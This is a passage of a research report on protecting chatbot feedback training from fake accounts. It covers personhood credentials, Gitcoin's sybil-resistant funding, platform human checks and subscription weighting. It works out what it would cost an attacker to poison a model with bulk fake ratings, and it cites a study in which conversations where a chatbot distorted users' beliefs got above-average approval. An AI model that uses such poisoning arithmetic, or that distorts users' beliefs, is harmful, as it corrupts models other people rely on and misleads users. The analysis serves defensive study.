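The evidence that people sell World credentials is thinner than the evidence from Idena. *SoK* (2023) mentions reports that biometric data from Worldcoin was easy to find on the black market, and concludes that someone could buy identities in bulk, but it gives no prices or numbers. Stolen iris data may also be of little use to a buyer, who would want the credential's secret key or the phone that holds it. Other identity checks have a similar problem. The gaming platform FACEIT asks some verified players for a new selfie to catch people who bought an already verified profile, according to its *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ*.

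World has a comparable defense, Face Auth, which checks the holder's face on their phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft alternative that would run the check on a protected cloud server and tie the result to the credential and the service's request. Both should make a sold credential harder to use, but neither would stop a renter who pays the owner to show their face when asked, as Idena's puppeteers paid members to solve puzzles.

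### Fake donors at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has tried both identity checks and discounts for similar behavior. It began with quadratic funding, a formula that rewards projects with many supporters. If donors give a project amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project should receive

total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

One person who gives $100 produces a total of $100. If the same person gives $1 from each of 100 accounts, the total is 100², or $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. Gitcoin then scales all subsidies to fit a fixed pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000, so a successful attacker takes money from other projects.

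Gitcoin Passport checks donors' identities by asking them to link one or more social media accounts and pay some tokens. Donors can raise their identity scores by staking tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit (*Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024)). These checks don't prove that a donor is unique, but each additional fake donor requires more accounts and more money.

In late 2023 Gitcoin introduced a formula that discounts similar donors, which Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) describe in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. It treats everyone who gave to a project as a group and splits each donor's weight among the groups in proportion to their donations. To calculate a project's subsidy, it goes through every ordered pair of groups *g* and *h* and adds

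√(weighted donations from people only in *g* × weighted donations from people only in *h*).

A project therefore earns a subsidy only if its donors also support other projects that differ from donor to donor. The table applies both formulas to a project whose only donors are 100 fake accounts giving $1 each. The subsidies are in dollars, before Gitcoin scales them to the pool.

| What else the fake accounts do | Quadratic funding | New formula |
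|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,900 | 0 |
| Half give $1 to project A and half give $1 to project B | 9,900 | 50 |
| Each gives $1 to a different project | 9,900 | 4,950 |

The formula stops simple attacks completely, but an attacker who varies the accounts' other donations gets back half of the old subsidy for an extra $100. It also gives less weight to honest people who independently reach the same conclusions, as one of Gitcoin's volunteer managers complained.

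The managers of 32 of the next 38 funding rounds (84%) chose the new formula or a blend of the two. Miller and colleagues give an adoption rate of 89%, which matches the share of the money, about $4 million of $4.5 million. All eight managers they interviewed thought the formula distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. Some credited it with reducing fraud. But Miller and colleagues did not design it mainly to stop fake donors, and they give no figures for fake donations before and after its adoption. Their simulations, with 25 donors, included no fake accounts.

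### Reddit's and X's checks

Both platforms now ask some users to prove that they are human, but only after software has flagged them. In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would use signals such as posting speed to find suspected bots and then ask those accounts to verify that they are human. Options include Apple and Google passkeys, YubiKey (a small hardware key), Face ID, World ID and, in some countries, government documents, according to The News International's *Human or bot?*.

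World ID aims to show that a person is unique, while a passkey or YubiKey shows that someone has a device. An attacker will choose whichever option is cheapest, so the check is only as strong as the weakest one.

X started a similar check in October. It may ask for a selfie video or a Face ID or Touch ID scan if an account shows "unusual or automated-looking activity" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). It also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026).

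A hand wave doesn't identify the person waving, so one person could pass the check for many accounts. Face ID compares a face with the one saved on that phone, and X doesn't learn from it whether the same face has passed the check for another account. X could compare selfie videos across accounts, but Hutchinson doesn't describe such a step.

Neither company appears to have published how many flagged accounts passed, failed or ignored the request. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day on average, but it gave that figure when it announced the checks, so the figure doesn't measure their effect.

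### What a credential would change for ratings

A proof-of-personhood credential makes a per-user cap on ratings much closer to a per-person cap. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 poisoned ratings and each user can submit at most 5. With ordinary accounts, the attacker buys 200 phone codes for $52. With credentials, the attacker needs 200 people, and if each rented out a credential for a hypothetical $5, the attack would cost $1,000.

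Detection also becomes more effective, because an attacker can't replace a banned account for $0.26. The banned person's phone would produce the same nullifier again, so the attacker has to find someone new. This advantage depends on how the issuer handles lost and expired credentials. If people can easily report a credential lost and receive a new key, they also get a new nullifier, and the ban no longer applies. Expiry has the same effect if each renewal changes the key. With monthly credentials, a yearly cap of 5 would then become 60.

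A credential doesn't show who chose the rating, so the 300 paid customers in the earlier example would all pass. Someone could also verify once and then let software hold the conversations for well under a cent each. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI, and expect them to appear wherever one credential can open unlimited accounts. Limiting the accounts per credential makes such farms more expensive but doesn't remove the reason to run them, as Idena shows.

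Porcelli's analysis of tokens reaches the same conclusion. The system deliberately lets people give tokens to their own software, and a site can't distinguish those tokens from rented ones. People have good reasons to let an assistant use a chatbot or a website for them. A company that wants only human opinions would need a separate check when a rating is submitted.

Few people have credentials so far. Even if everyone World has verified used ChatGPT, they would make up about 3.6% of the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025. A company that trained only on their ratings would ignore ratings from nearly everyone else. It could instead use verified users as a comparison group and look for claims that are popular among unverified accounts but not among verified ones. The comparison would work best on common questions, because few verified people would have rated answers about an obscure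 company.

No AI company appears to have tied the weight of a user's ratings to proof of personhood. Google may ask for a selfie video before it unlocks certain features, to confirm that bots did not create the account or use it for abuse such as spam, according to Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video*. The video is more like X's check than a credential, and Google doesn't present it as a condition for giving feedback on Gemini. Altman has a role in both OpenAI and the organization behind World ID, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced that ChatGPT's feedback system uses World ID.

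### Exclusion, surveillance and power

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional and accepting several kinds. For ratings, the harm is milder than losing access to a service. People without a credential could still use the chatbot, but the model would learn less from them, much as it learns less from new users when a company weights ratings by account age.

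Privacy is a harder objection to answer. Zero-knowledge proofs hide a person's identity in the credential itself, but a service can still recognize people by their network address or browser. Porcelli also notes that a government that issues both the identity data and the tokens would know who obtains tokens and how often, though not where they use them. The conversation attached to a chatbot rating may also contain the user's name, employer or medical history, which strong cryptography does little to protect.

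An issuer that stores almost nothing about people protects their privacy better, but it has trouble replacing a lost credential without letting someone claim two. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so a person who loses a credential doesn't have to wait long for the next one. They also acknowledge that people may speak less freely even if they only suspect that someone can trace them, and that readers may dismiss those who choose not to verify.

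Issuers also gain power over everyone who depends on them. They can refuse to enroll someone, charge services or secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. The World Foundation currently controls World's rules but plans to share control over time. The system has been able to charge apps a fee since April 2026, but as of 6 October the foundation had not announced that it was using this feature, according to Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing* (2026).

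Adler and colleagues' main answer is to have several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust, and to audit them. Having several issuers weakens the limit on each person. If a chatbot accepted credentials from five issuers and used 5 ratings from each credential, one person could contribute 25 ratings, and 1,000 poisoned ratings would take 40 people instead of the 200 needed with one issuer. If one of the five issuers created fake credentials, an attacker could submit all 1,000 ratings without using any real people.

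## Usage and survey data: who pays, who rates and whose preferences count

Few people have a personhood credential, but more than 50 million subscribe to ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). A company could treat payment as a sign that an account is real and count subscribers' ratings more heavily than free users'. This would make an attack more expensive, though by much less than the subscription price suggests. It would also give more influence to people who can afford to pay.

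### The price of paid influence

In the earlier examples, a subscription cost $20 a month and an American phone code cost $0.26. The company can also see which card was used for each subscription, so an attacker with 100 paid accounts needs many cards or has to reuse a few, which links the accounts. Anthropic cited shared payment methods when it accused DeepSeek of running fraudulent accounts.

Requiring payment protects less against fake ratings when people can use stolen cards or free trials. Someone using a stolen card doesn't pay for the account, and the company may have trained on its ratings before the card's owner disputes the charge. A free trial gives an account paid status at no charge. A company could wait to count ratings until the payment has cleared and the dispute period has ended, but that would also delay honest subscribers' ratings. The $20 subscription price may therefore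 overstate what a paid fake account costs, though no AI company appears to have published how many of its subscriptions are fraudulent.

Suppose 5% of users pay, everyone rates equally often, and each paid rating counts ten times. Paying users then hold

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.5 / 1.45 = 34.5%

of the total weight. A small group of free fake accounts keeps 1 / 1.45, or 69%, of its former share, so it loses a little less than a third. The attacker can make up the loss by opening 45% more free accounts. If the attack needed 200 accounts before, its price rises from $52 to about $75.

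The attacker could buy subscriptions instead, but each would count ten times as much as a free account and cost about 77 times as much. Paid influence becomes the cheaper kind only above

break-even weight = price of a paid account / price of a free account = $20 / $0.26 ≈ 77.

This number depends heavily on both prices. OpenAI offers a plan at about $5 a month in India, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. An attacker will buy the cheapest plan that earns the extra weight.

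| Price of a free account | Break-even weight with a $20 plan | Break-even weight with a $5 plan |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (average British phone code) | 200 | 50 |
| $0.26 (average American phone code) | 77 | 19 |
| $3 (phone plan from a trusted carrier, as X requires) | 6.7 | 1.7 |

A company that makes free accounts harder to fake should therefore reduce the extra weight it gives subscribers' ratings. The same formula applies to verified users. If people rented out personhood credentials for the hypothetical $5 used earlier, a verified rating could count up to 19 times as much as an ordinary one before attackers switched to renting credentials.

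Raising paying users' weight past the break-even point can make an attack cheaper again if the attack needs a fixed share of the total weight. With equal weights, matching the influence of one average user costs $0.26. With a $20 plan, this cost rises to about $1.25 at the break-even weight of 77, then falls toward $1 as the weight grows further. If the company ignores free users, each fake account costs 77 times as much, but the attacker has only a twentieth as many people to outvote. With a $5 plan, ignoring free users would lower the cost to $0.25, slightly less than with no weighting.

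Researchers don't yet know whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned ratings. If it does, diluting them with heavier honest ratings may not help, and the way the company applies the weight matters a lot. The company can repeat each rating from a paying user ten times in the training data, or keep all of those ratings and a random tenth of the ratings from free users. Both methods give paying users 34.5% of the weight. The table shows the cheapest attack for 1,000 poisoned ratings with a cap of 5 ratings per account, $20 subscriptions and $0.26 free accounts.

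| What the company does | Cost if the attack needs a fixed share | Cost if it needs a fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every rating once | $52 | $52 |
| Repeats each paid rating ten times | $75 | $52 |
| Keeps a random tenth of the free ratings | $75 | $520 |
| Uses only paid ratings | $200 | $4,000 |

A company that doesn't know which case applies is safer discarding ratings from free users than repeating ratings from paying users. But keeping only a tenth of the free users' ratings discards about 86% of all honest ratings.

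### Who uses ChatGPT and who pays

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed public data on chatbot users. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI and had access to its records. Among weekly users whose first names the researchers could classify, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 48% by June 2025. Among adults who gave their age, people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages. From May 2024 to May 2025, use grew especially fast in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000.

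These figures leave out business plans, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of training. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of 700 million weekly users to overstate the number of people, because one person can have several accounts. A cap per account therefore gives some honest people more than one allowance.

By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users. It had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, according to Search Engine Land. Consumer subscribers were about 5.6% of weekly users. The Decoder cites an estimate that almost 90% of users live outside the United States and Canada.

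None of these sources breaks down subscribers by income, age or sex. OpenAI's researchers knew which plan each user had, but the paper doesn't report who pays. Subscribers are probably concentrated in richer countries, because a $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 2.4% of GDP per person in a country at $10,000 and 0.6% in one at $40,000. Cheaper local plans will reduce this difference.

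As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of users live in the United States and Canada, and 20% of them pay, compared with 3.3% of users elsewhere, so that 5% of all users subscribe. If subscribers have a weight of 10 and everyone else has a weight of 1, the two countries' share of total influence rises from 10% to 19%. At the break-even weight of 77, it rises to 34%.

### Who gives ratings

People rate few of the answers they get from language models. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and found about 60,000 rated answers after which the user sent another message. This implies roughly 600 million such ratings across the service, or less than one a year per weekly user. ChatGPT handled hundreds of billions of messages in that time, so users gave such ratings to roughly one answer in a thousand.

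If OpenAI trained on all 600 million ratings and an attacker had to supply a tenth as many, the attack would take 60 million ratings. With a cap of 5 ratings per account, the attacker would need 12 million accounts, and the phone verification codes for them would cost about $3.1 million. OpenAI hasn't said how many ratings it trains on, and a smaller sample would reduce the cost in proportion.

Ratings were also rare among professionals at work. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left at least one rating in about 2% of conversations. The researchers think the developers weren't motivated to interrupt their work. Some people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) also found it hard to put into words what was wrong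 with an answer.

Studies disagree about whether people's reactions to chatbots are mostly positive. In Chatterji's sample, 86% of rated ChatGPT answers had a thumbs up. When the team used a language model to classify users' follow-up messages, signs of satisfaction were more than four times as common as dissatisfaction by July 2025, though the model agreed only slightly with human judges. Studies of other chatbots found that typed reactions were mostly negative. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of developers' messages, and it rated about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, found about 15 times as many negative typed reactions as positive ones. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages were positive reactions, because satisfied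 people often just leave.

When typed praise is this rare, fake praise is diluted by fewer real examples than a fake thumbs up would be. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got only 8,448 positive training examples from a million conversations. If someone had added 1,000 fake thank-yous and the software had recognized them all, they would have made up about 11% of the positive examples. A company that trains on typed reactions could limit the effect by setting a separate cap on each account's positive examples.

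Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of chatbot raters by age, sex or income, but there is some evidence on what they reward. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got an above-average share of thumbs up, as did those in which the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had let the model make a value judgment for them or had acted on its advice in a way that wasn't their own, and these conversations often contained signs of regret.

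This weakens the hope that honest users will vote down an attacker's false claim. Users who know the claim is false may do so, but those who believe it may well give it a thumbs up. Other training data can offset some of this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts did not much change the share of risky answers. The software that classified the answers was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

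### Customers who pay more and count less

Weighting by payment assumes that a company trains on its best customers' data, but AI companies promise many of these customers not to train on theirs. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* and *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describe ChatGPT's defaults. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) describes an April 2026 change to the policy for Copilot, its coding assistant.

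| Product | Used for training unless the user opts out | Left out by default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free, Plus and Pro | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare, Teachers and the API |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ | Business and Enterprise, and students and teachers with free Pro accounts |

The Copilot data includes feedback as well as prompts and code, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. *Only with opt-out*, from heise online, reports the exemption for students and teachers.

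By OpenAI's figures, about 15% of its paying users are on business plans. By default, a nurse on a hospital's plan or a teacher on a school's has no influence on the next model, while someone using the free version at home does. Giving paying users' feedback more weight would therefore not help people on business plans. Many of their tasks may also be missing from the feedback, since only 27% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025 were about work.

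The exclusions also remove some of the accounts that are hardest to fake, since posing as a hospital is probably harder than posing as one more consumer. Companies have good reason to exclude business customers' data, because those customers want it kept confidential. They can still let customers opt in. OpenAI does this for API customers, for example when they give feedback in its testing tool, the Playground. Attackers can opt in too, so a company would need to check who did.

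Employees are another group that outsiders can't easily join. The Decoder reports that GitHub's internal tests with data from Microsoft employees produced higher acceptance rates for Copilot's suggestions. But one company's staff have much narrower needs than its customers do.

### Different raters, different models

The choice of raters matters only if people's preferences differ and those differences affect the trained model. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains feedback from many kinds of people, collected to study how preferences vary with individual and cultural background. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2025 comparison of 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries found much less variety in the models' preferences than in the people's.

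Ali and colleagues then tested the effect on training directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale. The researchers used DPO to tune seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on an equal number of ratings from each of two groups.

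| Groups | Difference between the raters | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | Training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 3.5 points lower |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | Training on liberals' ratings gave an emotional awareness score 4.9 points higher |
| Black and White participants | Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | Training on White participants' ratings gave an emotional awareness score 4.6 points higher |

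The differences were small but consistent across the seven models. They don't show which group's model is better, because GPT-4o mini scored the answers. If its scoring of emotional awareness is closer to White liberals' views, their models would score higher for that reason alone. GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' own backgrounds could also influence their judgments.

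People also disagreed a lot within each group. Agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Giving a group the right total weight therefore doesn't determine which of its members the model learns from.

Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. In another experiment, Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling these disagreements. Larger reductions in toxicity relative to the untuned model are better.

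| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

The last method did badly partly because it left so little data. The amount of data can't explain why averaging did better than majority voting, since both produce one rating per answer. The minority's views seem to have contained useful information.

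Keeping minority ratings gives fake accounts more influence. If two honest people and one fake account rate the same answer, the honest people can outvote the fake account under majority voting, but keeping every rating gives it a third of the weight. A company that wants to learn from minorities will therefore also learn from small groups of fake accounts, unless it can identify them by other means. This tradeoff doesn't arise for most chat answers, because only one person rates each answer and there is no majority to take.

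### Four ways to distribute influence

Equal weights with a cap give every account the same influence. The rule is simple, and nobody has to prove their income, age or identity. But it is easy to attack, because anyone can gain influence by opening more accounts. The model learns from the people who choose to rate, who may differ from its users as a whole.

A company could instead weight ratings to match a target population, as pollsters do. Each group's ratings get a weight of

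share of the population / share of the ratings.

If ratings are weighted to match the population, and people over 65 are 10% of the population but 1% of raters, each of their ratings counts ten times. This corrects imbalances like the one ChatGPT had when most of its users were men. The company has to decide whether the population is its users, a country or the world, and that choice changes the model. It also has to know which group each rater belongs to, and ChatGPT's age data are self-reported.

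An attacker can exploit this by joining whichever group has the highest weight. Suppose 10,000 people each cast one rating, 100 of them are over 65, and the method gives that group 10% of the total influence. Twenty fake accounts that claim to be 70 years old would make up a sixth of the group and have 1.7% of the total influence, compared with 0.2% under equal weights. The group's share can't exceed 10% however many fake accounts join it, but with enough of them the attacker could control nearly all of that share.

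If accounts were weighted by what they cost to fake, a $20 subscriber would count 77 times as much as a free user at the average American phone price. Attackers would gain nothing by choosing one type of account over another, and an attack that needs a fixed share of the influence would cost nearly five times as much as under equal weights. But the 5% of users who pay would hold about 80% of the influence. A weight of 10 would reduce their share to about a third but give up most of the protection. To separate protection against fake accounts from the choice of whose preferences count, the company could train on equal weights and use subscribers only as a comparison group, as it could with verified users.

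The remaining option is to stop forcing everyone's preferences into one model. Ali and colleagues describe proposals for models that can take on a chosen perspective or offer several reasonable answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites newer methods, including one that adapts models to the preferences of different communities. People who like short answers and people who like long ones could then both get what they want.

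Training a separate model for each group of users contains an attack but can make each model easier to poison. Suppose a company divides its users into 20 equal groups, and an attack on the undivided service took 1,000 ratings from 200 accounts, which cost $52. If an attack needs a fixed share of the ratings, poisoning one group's model takes 50 ratings, or 10 accounts at a cap of 5 ratings each, which cost $2.60. If it needs a fixed number of ratings, poisoning one model still costs $52, and poisoning all 20 costs $1,040. In either case, an attacker who wants to reach only one group, such as speakers of a particular language, pays no more than before.

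The division could go down to individuals, so that a rating changes only the answers its author receives and fake accounts affect nobody else. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that remembers a user's values may also be less likely to distort their judgment. But one person's correction of a wrong dose would never reach the next person who asked, so the company would lose what made user feedback attractive.
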